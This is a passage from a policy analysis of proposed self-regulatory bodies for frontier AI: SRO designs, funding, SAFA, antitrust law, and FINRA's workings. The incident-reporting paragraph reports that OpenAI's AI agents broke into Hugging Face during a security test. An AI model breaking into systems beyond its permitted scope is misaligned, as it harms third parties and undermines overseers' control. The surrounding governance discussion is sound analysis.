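Thomas starts from *Trump v. Slaughter*, the June 2026 Supreme Court decision that lets the president dismiss the heads of nearly every federal agency. He reasons that no supervisor will be independent of the White House, so the supervisor should be chosen for its expertise, and independence has to come from the private body's board. He passes over the SEC because, although it knows how to supervise SROs, it lacks the technical staff and clearances to judge a model's cyber or biological abilities. A new agency could take years to create. He would instead split CAISI. Its model testers would form the core of a supervisor within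 the Commerce Department, and its work on standards and foreign models would stay at NIST.

CAISI has the right expertise, but it would be a fragile supervisor. Kahn reports that the head who took over after the White House's April intervention resigned in July, after about three months. Under Thomas's plan, CAISI would approve the SRO's rules and budget, hear appeals and decide which companies must join.

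Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Members would elect the industry governors jointly, whereas Thomas's April proposal gave each company a seat. He argues that elected governors are less able to push rules that favour a single firm. The change may make little difference because there would be so few members. In April Thomas expected perhaps a dozen, and Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so five elected seats could easily go one to each company.

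New independent governors would need approval from both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors. Suppose the board has seven independent and five industry governors, and one independent seat falls vacant. A nominating committee with an independent majority puts forward a candidate, who needs the votes of at least three industry governors and four of the six remaining independents. The supervisor can then veto the approved candidate. Requiring both groups' votes should keep out candidates whom the independents distrust as too close to the companies, as well as candidates whom the companies would refuse to work with.

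But it also allows three industry governors to block every candidate. If they did so while three independent governors' terms ran out, industry would hold a five-to-four majority. Thomas gives the supervisor a veto over new governors but no power to fill an empty seat. The law would need to keep governors in office until their successors took office, or let the supervisor appoint someone after a deadline.

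The SRO's technical staff would draft the rules, and the supervisor would have to approve them. Thomas worries that the SRO might write one set of rules to satisfy the law and then stop. The supervisor could therefore request a rule on a particular subject by a fixed date, and write its own if the SRO was late or its rule was inadequate. For instance, it might give the SRO 120 days to write a rule for models that can copy themselves to other computers. To restrain a supervisor with political motives, Thomas would limit the subjects it could act on, require it to give reasons and let companies challenge it in court.

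This arrangement gives up some of the speed that was a main argument for a private body. In April, Thomas wanted small changes to take effect at once, but in July he wrote that the private nondelegation doctrine prevents any SRO rule from taking effect without government approval. These positions are hard to reconcile unless the supervisor could approve a whole class of routine updates in advance.

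Thomas also says more about enforcement than Google or Hassabis do. Examiners who had no part in designing the tests would audit a developer's work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Models used only internally would also have to pass safety tests. A company that disputed a finding would first try to settle it, and could then appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor, and finally to a federal court. The SRO would handle lighter penalties, such as extra testing, while the supervisor would focus on large fines and suspensions.

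Thomas expects members to support enforcement because each wants its rivals scrutinized. That incentive is real, but a handful of companies that sit on the same board for years could also come to tolerate one another's violations. The supervisor's power to punish a company directly is a better safeguard, provided the supervisor has its own staff.

Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote. US cloud services and resellers could offer a foreign model only after the SRO had certified the version they were deploying. Open-weight models need different treatment, because their developers may have no reason to cooperate and anyone can modify the model afterwards. The supervisor would keep a register of open-weight models that had passed publicly funded tests. A US company that deployed one would have to declare, under threat of a penalty, that it had not weakened the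 model's safeguards. Thomas admits that none of this would stop a determined individual, but he is aiming at businesses, which account for most use and much of the risk.

All this requires a law. As a first step, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, which can exempt voluntary agreements between companies from antitrust liability. The companies could then form a provisional SRO, and the government could buy AI only from those that met the SRO's standards.

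### What happens when a company stops paying

Thomas puts the cost of a skilled AI engineer at $1 million a year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a standards body employs 200 people at that cost and spends $100 million a year on computing for its tests. It would need $300 million a year, twenty times CAISI's budget for 2026. If five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $60 million a year.

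If the body then fails one developer's model and that developer leaves, either the other four pay $75 million each or the body loses $60 million. If the body has already committed its computing budget, the whole loss falls on salaries and it has to lay off 60 people. If a second developer leaves and the rest make up the difference, the remaining three pay $100 million each, so every departure gives the others a stronger reason to leave. Even a threat to leave might make the body more lenient in its next verdict.

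Thomas would instead put a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Suppose US spending on this computing is $300 billion a year and the levy is 0.1%. A developer that buys $40 billion of computing would pay about $40 million through higher prices, however much it dislikes the body's verdicts. It could avoid the levy only by buying computing abroad. If it moved all $40 billion of its purchases, the levy would raise $260 million instead of $300 million, and a rate of about 0.115% would make up the difference.

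| Invented case | Yearly income | Staff, after $100 million for computing |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers pay $60 million each | $300 million | 200 |
| One leaves, the others pay $75 million each | $300 million | 200 |
| One leaves, the others pay no more | $240 million | 140 |
| Levy of 0.1% on $300 billion of computing | $300 million | 200 |
| Same levy after $40 billion of computing moves abroad | $260 million | 160 |

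The levy would prevent a developer from withdrawing mainly because it is compulsory, and a mandatory fee on the five developers would do the same. The levy would also collect money from users who run foreign and open-weight models on American machines. The money would still come through AI companies, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the largest sellers of computing power and also build models. The law would have to charge them for the computing they use themselves.

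Thomas would have the statute set a minimum and a maximum rate. The minimum matters because the supervisor approves the budget. Without it, a hostile administration could deprive the body of funds, even if an angry developer no longer could.

### The Council on Foreign Relations design

Nguyen and colleagues would object to a levy because they oppose any AI company money in the process that defines what "safe" and "tested" mean. In the illustration, they would let developers pay for the $100 million of computing but not the salary of anyone who sets a pass mark.

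Nguyen and colleagues would give each function to a different kind of institution. An engineering consortium such as MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks, could run the shared testing tools. Organisations with a record of public service would carry out the evaluations. For example, a research institution like RAND, which has experience of classified national security work, could be paired with a civil liberties group like the Center for Democracy & Technology. Nguyen and colleagues would also protect funding for tests of a model's effects on privacy and other rights.

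The proposals' weak point is the money for writing standards, which they require to be "neutral" without naming a source. A philanthropist with a fortune in AI shares would hardly be neutral, and CAISI's small budget suggests that Congress may not provide much.

The proposals address the problem of withdrawal by tying funding to access. A developer would sign a single agreement to make payments for several years and give evaluators access to its models, including unreleased ones, so it could not quietly reduce one commitment while advertising the other. Withdrawing would be more embarrassing for the developer, but it would also do more damage, because the evaluators would lose funding and access at once. Only a law or an enforceable contract could prevent that.

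Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that a single test can yet judge a frontier model reliably. Benchmarks become too easy, results contain unreported errors, and a model can change after it has passed. They would instead certify a company's testing and monitoring process, and describe early evaluations as provisional. This conflicts with Hassabis's plan to require models to pass before they can enter the American market. If the tests are as immature as Nguyen and colleagues believe, this requirement would exclude some safe models and certify some dangerous ones.

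### Acceptance by other countries

Google hopes other governments will sign reciprocity agreements, under which a model that passed in the United States would automatically count as verified abroad. Thomas also sees reciprocity as the long-term answer, with each country testing its own companies' models. Nguyen and colleagues expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept a body that American companies pay for. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups from the start. Thomas would not give foreign firms a vote, but that is compatible with giving seats to allied governments. Foreign board members would still need clearances to see the most sensitive findings.

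Allies have another reason for caution, because a foreign regulator that relied on an American body would depend on the American president as well as on American companies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic offered the European Union access to its Mythos model in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost that access days later when Washington imposed export controls.

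A strict American test might spread to other countries without any international agreement. Kahn compares it to the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration, which many countries' regulators rely on when they approve a medicine. Developers anywhere would have to pass the test to sell to American customers. But he points out that a government that built a powerful model for its own military would not need access to the American market, so the body would never test that model.

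### OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers whose models the government held back in June, had both asked for a public authority to have the central role. OpenAI's blueprint, dated June 2, would make CAISI a permanent institution with a director who reports to a cabinet member. Once CAISI was ready, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend improvements but could not block a model. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model.

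If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to meet its deadlines. Congress or the White House could therefore weaken the rule by cutting CAISI's budget, without changing the law. OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI's methods existed, the state rules would be gone with nothing to replace them.

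OpenAI later repeated its support for federal testing through CAISI in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. Axios reported that Altman has separately called for an American-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies.

Anthropic wants the government to have more power. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, came out on June 10, eight days after OpenAI's plan. It compares frontier models to aircraft and argues for mandatory third-party tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government would be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

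The company's accompanying framework is more tentative. Anthropic (2026) offers several ways to "block or deter" dangerous releases and accepts that lawmakers might begin with a lighter one. In one version, an agency could act only on specific grounds, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of serious risk, and might have to persuade a court before imposing a penalty. Officials could not block a model because of their own suspicions or treat developers differently for unrelated reasons. Two days after Anthropic published the framework, the Commerce Department forced the company's models off the market without any of these protections.

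When the agency can act only on an evaluator's finding, a lenient evaluator can prevent it from acting. Anthropic therefore suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and that a common industry fund might pay them. A developer would then not choose its evaluator or be the evaluator's only source of income. Anthropic adds that a government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself.

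Anthropic's proposal also has a lower threshold than Google's or Thomas's, at 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, but it covers only companies with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. A company that meets either financial test and whose best model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under Anthropic's rules but not the other two.

| Plan | Who examines models | Who pays | What a bad result does |
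|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | The private body, with federal agencies | Mostly industry | Nothing binding at first, later no US release |
| Google | Audit firms check procedures, and later perhaps models | Industry | Unspecified |
| Thomas | The SRO's staff | Levy on compute providers | No deployment; penalties for breaches |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Public-interest institutions | Industry for tools, neutral money for standards | Unspecified |
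| OpenAI | CAISI | Taxpayers | Published findings, but no power to block |
| Anthropic | Independent evaluators, perhaps later an agency | Possibly a common industry fund or government | Fines or a ban on release, perhaps through a court |

### Objections and replies

Free-market critics dislike private bodies with public powers. In 2025 the *Washington Examiner* ran an argument for abolishing FINRA and similar organisations, which it called an "administrative state inside the administrative state". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes the same oddity: FINRA is legally a Delaware non-profit corporation, yet it has the equivalent of government judges and needs the SEC's approval for its rules. However, the *Examiner*'s *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defended such a body for AI, arguing that the technology moves too fast for ordinary federal rule-making. The Cato Institute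 (2026), a libertarian think tank, sketches a modest version in which technical organisations would write tests for particular problems, such as cybersecurity, without covering every model.

Thomas responds to the objection that the body would have unaccountable power by proposing a supervisor, public comment and appeals to a court. Each of these would make the body more accountable but slower, and more like the government agency its supporters want to avoid.

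Critics who want stricter regulation doubt that a body funded by the AI companies would be strict with them. Kahn cites complaints that FINRA is too lenient toward the large brokers that fund it, and quotes the technology analyst Carmi Levy, who called Hassabis's proposal a "self-serving roadmap". Thomas replied in April that AI companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and that an SRO would replace this with a formal, public process. An SRO would more likely add to the lobbying than replace it, since no proposal would stop the companies from also lobbying Congress. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, would accept an SRO only as one part of AI regulation.

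Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now leads a safety research organisation, sees practical reasons to start with voluntary reviews. But Kahn quotes him as saying that the plan "absolutely" needed a clear path to mandatory ones, and he also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards. The lack of a clear path to mandatory reviews is the largest gap in Hassabis's essay, and a law could close it by setting an end date for the voluntary stage.

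Another objection is that a public agency could do this work. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory let an agency pay high salaries, collect money from industry and write rules quickly, but argues that in practice it grants these freedoms to SROs and not to agencies. The special hiring powers that the government used for its semiconductor programme, which OpenAI's blueprint mentions, are a partial counterexample, although they allowed only salaries well below a million dollars. Khan thinks that with only about five developers to examine, a government-run system could be faster and more independent than one that depends on a new private industry of assessors.

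Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* argues that no new framework will matter if the president can still use export controls to shut down a model, as happened to Anthropic. Congress would have to bind those powers to the same standards. None of the company plans does this, although Anthropic's demand for equal treatment and court review comes closest.

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, takes the point about presidential power furthest. He argues that after *Slaughter* the president can dismiss any federal supervisor, so the United States should build an independent standards board and a corps of auditors without federal supervision. His model is international accounting. The profession set up a standards committee in 1973 and ran it as a club for about 25 years. In 2001 a reform separated the board from the industry that paid for it. Its full-time members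 gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

Thomas also relies on a private board for independence, but he thinks only a law can compel companies to join. Gadinis's own account supports Thomas, since in it the accounting club reformed itself only after the SEC refused to recognise its rules, and the standards became compulsory because governments required them.

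## The body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic without government oversight

By September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body that would open with no government supervisor. Formally, this is close to the independent board that Gadinis recommends, but the companies had first sought a body with government involvement and went ahead on their own when the White House did not create one.

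### How the supervised plan stalled

According to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, the heads of the three companies had agreed in their summer plans on outside testing and a single standards body, but not on how much power the federal government should have.

The White House drafted an executive order for a body that government and industry would run together. The draft did not win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). In a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

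These accounts are compatible, since two executives with access to the president could have led officials to stop supporting the draft. Both men had commercial reasons to object. Meta competes with the three companies and had no part in their talks, and Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer, so a slowdown would probably hurt its sales. But the claim that their opposition stopped the order comes from unnamed people, and officials may have had their own reasons for stopping it.

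The same unnamed people said the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. If so, the lack of government oversight was partly the government's choice.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began their discussions before September 12, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. On that day Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development and for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On September 15 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's proposal. On September 24 The Information reported a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and a hoped-for launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

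Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI also signed the White House accord of September 29, which is separate from SAFA. Each company promised to hire an outside auditor, set up internal controls and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the whole effort. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord has no enforcement mechanism. Each company runs its own controls under the accord, whereas SAFA would write rules for all of them.

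### What is confirmed

OpenAI has confirmed little beyond the project's existence. Most of what the public knows about SAFA comes from anonymous sources who spoke to The Information, and the news outlets that repeated its account added little reporting. Stan notes that The Next Web had not verified the story.

| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on a standards body | OpenAI's public statement |
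| The FINRA-style model comes from Hassabis | OpenAI's public statement and Hassabis's essay |
| The name, the launch date and the lack of government oversight | Unnamed sources |
| The four planned tasks | Unnamed sources |
| Candidates for the top jobs | Unnamed sources, who say that some candidates had not been approached |
| Budget, charter and penalties | No details reported |

By early December the companies appeared not to have announced a launch, charter or chief executive. The target date had not yet passed, but the terms that would determine SAFA's independence were still unknown.

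The working group reportedly discussed several candidates for chief executive or chair: Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) adds that the companies had approached Krishnan about the chief executive's job. A leader with political standing could help SAFA win government recognition later.

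The two people suggested for scientific adviser are Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano's board seat would conflict with any strict definition of an independent governor, so he would have to give it up or SAFA would have to limit him to an advisory role.

### The four planned tasks

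SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn companies' voluntary promises into specific requirements, and decide who is qualified to audit a developer.

The work on voluntary promises may be the most useful of these. Suppose three developers each promise to "test new models for dangerous biological abilities before release". One tests the finished model for two weeks with its safeguards switched off. Another tests an earlier version with the safeguards on. The third gives the finished model a set of multiple-choice questions. All three have kept their promise, but nobody can compare the results.

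A usable standard would specify which version of a model to test, the state of its safeguards, the time allowed and the number of attempts. It would also set the score at which a developer must add protection or delay the release. Engineers can settle most of these points, but that score depends on how much risk the public should bear. The standard could build on *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), which identifies where developers' safety frameworks agree with international risk-management standards and where they differ.

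A rule on incident reporting has to define what counts as an incident. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and code, during a security test. A rule that covered only products in customers' hands would miss this kind of incident. It would also miss warnings that come before any harm. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about cybersecurity months before the break-in and that the company had ignored them. A strong rule would therefore cover internal tests and serious warnings, set a deadline for reporting, and name someone outside the company to receive the reports.

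Setting qualifications for auditors has become more urgent since the September accord, in which each signatory promised to hire an outside auditor. Some seemingly neutral criteria would favour the companies. For example, requiring five years' experience with frontier models would exclude almost everyone who has not worked for a frontier developer. Capping the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client would do more for independence, but auditors would find the cap hard to meet in a market with so few clients.

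### Four undecided questions

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members doubt that CAISI has the resources to keep up and want to add tests to those CAISI runs. The choice largely determines SAFA's size. A body that only writes standards could operate with a few dozen specialists, while one that tests every frontier model would need roughly the hundreds of millions of dollars a year given in the earlier illustration.

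It is also unclear how SAFA would divide the work with CAISI. Tests that need classified information would have to stay with the government, so only unclassified tests could overlap. If both organisations tested the same model for hacking ability and reached different verdicts, the developer could cite the more favorable one. A simple agreement to publish their results together and explain any difference could prevent this.

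Joining SAFA and following its standards would be voluntary, according to 信報's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, although SAFA would decide which models count as frontier models and fall under the standards. The sources expected Meta and many open-weight developers to stay outside the first round of evaluations. Microsoft is not one of the three companies, though it helped found an earlier industry group and its chief executive endorsed Hassabis's plan.

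With only three members, the body could lose a third of its budget if one left. The three companies are also not fully independent of one another, because Google is an investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power.

The companies have not said what SAFA could do to a member that fails. A private body can impose penalties by contract, but only on companies that have signed and not yet left. Suppose a company would gain $200 million by releasing a model before it passed, and SAFA's contract set a fine of $300 million. The fine would deter the company if it had to remain a member, but if it could resign without penalty, it would resign first, release the model and keep the $200 million.

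SAFA could make leaving harder by requiring two years' notice and holding a deposit that a member would forfeit if it broke the rules during that time. American courts may refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of proportion to the expected loss, so SAFA might not be able to set the deposit high enough to deter violations. Publishing each failed test would be simpler and might hurt a member more, particularly if it sells to banks or hospitals, but the contract would have to let SAFA publish without the member's consent.

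### The Frontier Model Forum as a precedent

The three companies already belong to a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. They launched it with Microsoft in July 2023 to promote safety research, develop best practices and support independent evaluations, as Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) reported. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum is a member-supported non-profit and resembles a trade association more than a regulator.

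A company can join the Frontier Model Forum if it develops and deploys frontier models, shows a strong commitment to safety and will contribute to joint projects, according to Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*. The Forum itself decides what counts as a frontier model. It has published technical reports on testing and risk management, and it helped set up a research fund of more than $10 million, partly from philanthropists. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

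This work is useful, especially the agreement to share information, because a weakness in one company's model often exists in others. But the Forum has not been able to make a member finish a test before release, accept an outside auditor or publish a bad result. OpenAI shortened its testing and Anthropic dropped its safety guarantee while both were members, and neither needed the Forum's permission to do so.

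SAFA would be a real improvement on the Forum if its members signed enforceable contracts. Without them, it could easily differ from the Forum only in having more detailed documents. A person who had worked with the Forum expressed a similar doubt to The Information. According to 李, this person thought companies and policymakers sometimes respond to fears about a risk by founding a new organisation, whether or not it solves the problem.

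### Company standards and consensus standards

Companies can write a standard among themselves or use a consensus process in which other affected groups also vote. In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) usually leaves the writing of standards to organisations it accredits. It requires them to admit affected parties, answer objections in writing and hear appeals.

ANSI usually considers a safety standards committee balanced if no interest group holds more than a third of the seats. On a committee of 15, AI developers could hold up to five seats, and the other ten might go to business customers, security specialists, insurers, consumer groups and public officials. The developers could still explain why a test would not work, but they could not adopt a weak test alone. If only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic voted in SAFA, developers would hold every seat.

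The process can take years, and unpaid outsiders often contribute less than well-funded company engineers. A balanced committee can also settle on the lowest level of safety that everyone will accept. For frontier AI, it would make sense to use this slower process for lasting matters, such as what an auditor may inspect and when a company must report an incident, and to let technical staff update individual tests in between.

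Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a few executives and officials are making decisions about AI governance in private, without political accountability. Austin cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favored immediate federal regulation and argues that any system should be representative, transparent and accountable. Consensus procedures would partly answer Austin's objection. A balanced committee could be fairly representative and transparent, but it would not be politically accountable, because voters could not remove its members.

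### Antitrust risk and the Defense Production Act

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by their effects on competition. Anyone who suffers a loss from an illegal agreement can sue for three times that loss.

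The risk to SAFA depends on what its members agree to do. An agreement on how to measure a model's hacking ability would probably be safe, because each company could still decide what to release and when. An agreement that nobody may release a model until it passes is riskier, since it delays products that customers want. A joint slowdown is riskier still, because it looks much like a limit on output.

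Good intentions may not protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defense because Congress had decided in favor of competition, and judges could not exempt an industry on the ground that competition was harmful. AI companies that justified a joint slowdown by the dangers of their race would be making a very similar argument. They would do better to argue that common tests improve competition by helping customers compare models, though that argument supports a testing standard but hardly a slowdown.

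A company can always slow down on its own. After Amodei called for slower frontier development in September, Sam Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported the idea, and White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* describes backing from major developers. Public statements of support are not in themselves an illegal agreement. The companies would face more legal risk if they then exchanged release dates or assurances inside SAFA, because a plaintiff could argue that they made the deal at its meetings.

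Encouragement from the White House would not protect Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from antitrust liability. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had jointly propped up prices, the Supreme Court held that informal approval by government officials gave no immunity. The three AI companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge their plan, but a favorable answer would not prevent private lawsuits.

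Under a 2004 law, organisations that write voluntary consensus standards can limit antitrust damages to a plaintiff's actual losses, instead of three times that amount, by notifying the government. The law covers only organisations with open and balanced procedures, so SAFA would have to adopt something like ANSI's rules to qualify. The limit does not apply to the companies that take part, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still face triple damages.

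The Defense Production Act, the route Thomas suggests, offers much broader protection. The president or a delegated official must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. The government and the companies then draft a voluntary agreement, and the attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Government officials attend the meetings and keep records. Companies that act within the agreement gain a defence against antitrust claims. The agreement can last up to five years before it needs renewal.

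This route could cover a testing requirement and perhaps a slowdown, but it would end the plan to operate without government oversight. It would also require the administration to make an official finding of danger, and the president has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times. The government can end such an agreement early, so a president who disliked SAFA's verdicts could remove its legal protection. A statute would be more durable. Until there is one, SAFA's safest course is to write tests, collect incident reports and publish results, and leave release decisions to each company.

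### Would the standards favour the companies that write them?

Two days before OpenAI's confirmation, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but said the dispute was over who writes them and "who gets to participate". Gomez is not neutral, because Cohere competes with all three companies, but economists have long had the same worry about other industries.

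The simplest version of the charge is that the same rules would take up a larger share of a small company's budget than a large one's. Suppose that tests, audits and incident reports cost any developer $40 million a year. That would be 0.2% of the budget of a company that spends $20 billion a year, but 10%, a share fifty times as large, for one that spends $400 million.

The usual reply is that small companies would be exempt because the rules would cover only frontier models. The reported plan supports this, as the first evaluations would fall mainly on the three founders, which would be a strange way to raise rivals' costs. If SAFA stayed that narrow, outsiders would gain a small advantage, because they could release models without the delay of an evaluation.

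The reply gets weaker over time if SAFA defines a frontier model by what it can do. Suppose a model with a certain level of hacking ability costs $1 billion to build today, and the cost halves every year. In three years it would cost $125 million, and much smaller companies would cross the threshold. SAFA could avoid this by covering only the few best models at any time, but it would then ignore new models as dangerous as the ones it had restricted three years earlier. A better answer would be to keep the threshold tied to danger and base testing fees on a company's revenue, so that small developers could afford to comply.

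Even with lower fees, a standard would exclude open-weight models if it required developers to monitor users, suspend accounts and add safeguards after release. A company can do these things when it runs a model on its own servers, but it cannot do them for other people's copies once the weights are public. A standard that instead limited the danger that remains after safeguards would let each developer choose how to meet the limit, and open-weight models with modest abilities could pass. Some very capable ones would still fail, which would be legitimate if outsiders had set the limit.

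A voluntary standard may not stay voluntary. Banks might buy only from companies that meet it, insurers might charge other companies more, and a later law might adopt its text unchanged. 李 reports concern that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and that open-weight developers in particular would struggle to take part in writing its standards. If they were outside the first round, they would avoid the early costs but might have no say in rules they later had to follow.

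A dispute over electrical pipes shows that this can happen even in an organisation with open membership. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was about to vote on whether its widely used electrical code should allow plastic pipes for wiring, which competed with steel ones. Steel producers signed up 230 new members to attend the meeting and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastic-pipe maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court rejected the largest steel-pipe producer's claim of immunity from antitrust law. The plastic-pipe maker won damages, but by then the code had kept its product out of much of the market for years.

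With only three founding companies, SAFA could produce a similar result without a crowded meeting. The risk comes more from the companies' control over the threshold and the form of the rules than from today's costs. SAFA could reduce that risk by giving both decisions to a committee on which its founders hold a minority of seats, with others held by smaller and open-weight developers and people who don't sell AI.

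## FINRA: self-regulation of US brokers

A US stockbroker can't leave FINRA and stay in business, whereas a company could apparently leave SAFA whenever it disliked a verdict. Thomas points out that public companies can choose which stock exchange to list on, and so whose rules to follow, but brokers have only FINRA. Brokers could choose direct supervision by the SEC instead until Congress ended that option in 1983. FINRA has about 3,200 member firms with 630,000 registered staff, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

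FINRA's rules are mandatory for individual brokers as well as firms. New brokers must pass qualifying exams before they may sell securities, and FINRA can bar brokers from the industry for life.

### Fees, fines and the budget

FINRA (2026) budgeted for $1,623 million of income in 2026, about two-thirds of it from regulatory fees.

| Income | What it depends on | 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory fees | A firm's revenue, trading volume and number of registered staff | $1,089 million |
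| User fees | Exams, registrations, arbitration, reviews of advertising | $420 million |
| Contracts | Work for stock exchanges and other regulators | $114 million |

FINRA planned operating expenses of $1,224 million, plus $140 million for projects such as new technology and $94 million of one-off costs. The remaining $165 million would go into its reserves, which originally came from the sale of the Nasdaq stock market. The board wants the reserves to cover at least a year of spending, a cushion that a new AI body would lack.

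FINRA can't raise its fees without a formal filing to the SEC. In 2024 its board unanimously approved a plan of increases for 2025 to 2029, which FINRA then filed (FINRA 2024). Trading boomed soon afterwards, and FINRA returned $150 million to its members in two rebates. It also cut planned operating expenses by about 10%, partly by paying staff to leave. FINRA attributes the cut to greater efficiency, and that may be right. But the episode shows the limits of a compulsory levy, which kept the money coming but didn't stop the board from returning some of it to the firms instead of spending it on more inspections.

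Fines are a separate and much smaller source of income. FINRA leaves them out of its budget so that it never needs to impose any to pay its bills. In 2025 "fines and other" income came to $77.6 million, less than 5% of net revenue. The board or its finance committee must approve every use of the money, which can go to technology, education or reserves, but not to pay. Using fines to buy software still frees fee income for other things, which weakens the restriction. Thomas notes that critics still see a conflict of interest. With such small sums, though, FINRA has little financial reason to punish too harshly.

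### Who sits on the board

In January 2026, FINRA described its board as having 12 seats for public governors, ten for industry governors and one for the chief executive. The board appoints the public governors from candidates proposed by a nominating committee. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, and FINRA reserves those seats by firm size, including three for small brokerages (*Election Notice*, 2026).

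FINRA's board has a public majority, but its chair is an industry executive. In July, the board re-elected Scott Curtis, chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James, as chair (Randall, 2026, *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg*).

### How FINRA makes a rule and punishes a breach

FINRA staff draft a rule with advice from committees that include brokers, and often publish the draft for comment. The board votes on the revised text, and FINRA files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC can approve the rule, reject it or open a longer review, and by law has at most 240 days to decide. Thomas explains that minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. He copied this fast track in his April plan and dropped it in his July plan.

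Even simple rules can take a long time to reach the SEC. Brokerages have to inspect their own offices, and a FINRA pilot programme lets them do so remotely. FINRA asked for comments on rules for the modern workplace in April 2025. In June 2026 its board voted to make the pilot permanent, according to FINRA's *Report on June Meeting* (2026), but the proposal still had to go to the SEC. AI developers would release several generations of models in those fourteen months. The pilot is a better precedent for AI standards, because firms could use the new method while FINRA collected data on whether it worked.

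A disciplinary case can begin when FINRA examiners suspect that a broker has traded excessively in a retired customer's account to earn commissions. Enforcement staff then investigate, and the broker has to answer their questions or risk being barred from the industry. Thomas notes that people under investigation lack protections like the Fifth Amendment right to refuse to give the government self-incriminating evidence.

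Most cases end in a settlement. The rest go to a three-person panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The broker can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA committee with a majority from outside the industry, and FINRA's board can review the council's decision. The broker can then appeal to the SEC and after that to a federal appeals court. One such court has questioned how quickly FINRA may expel a firm.

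In 2025 FINRA barred 187 people, suspended 235 and expelled one firm. It also referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement.

### Failures and repairs, 1938 to 2026

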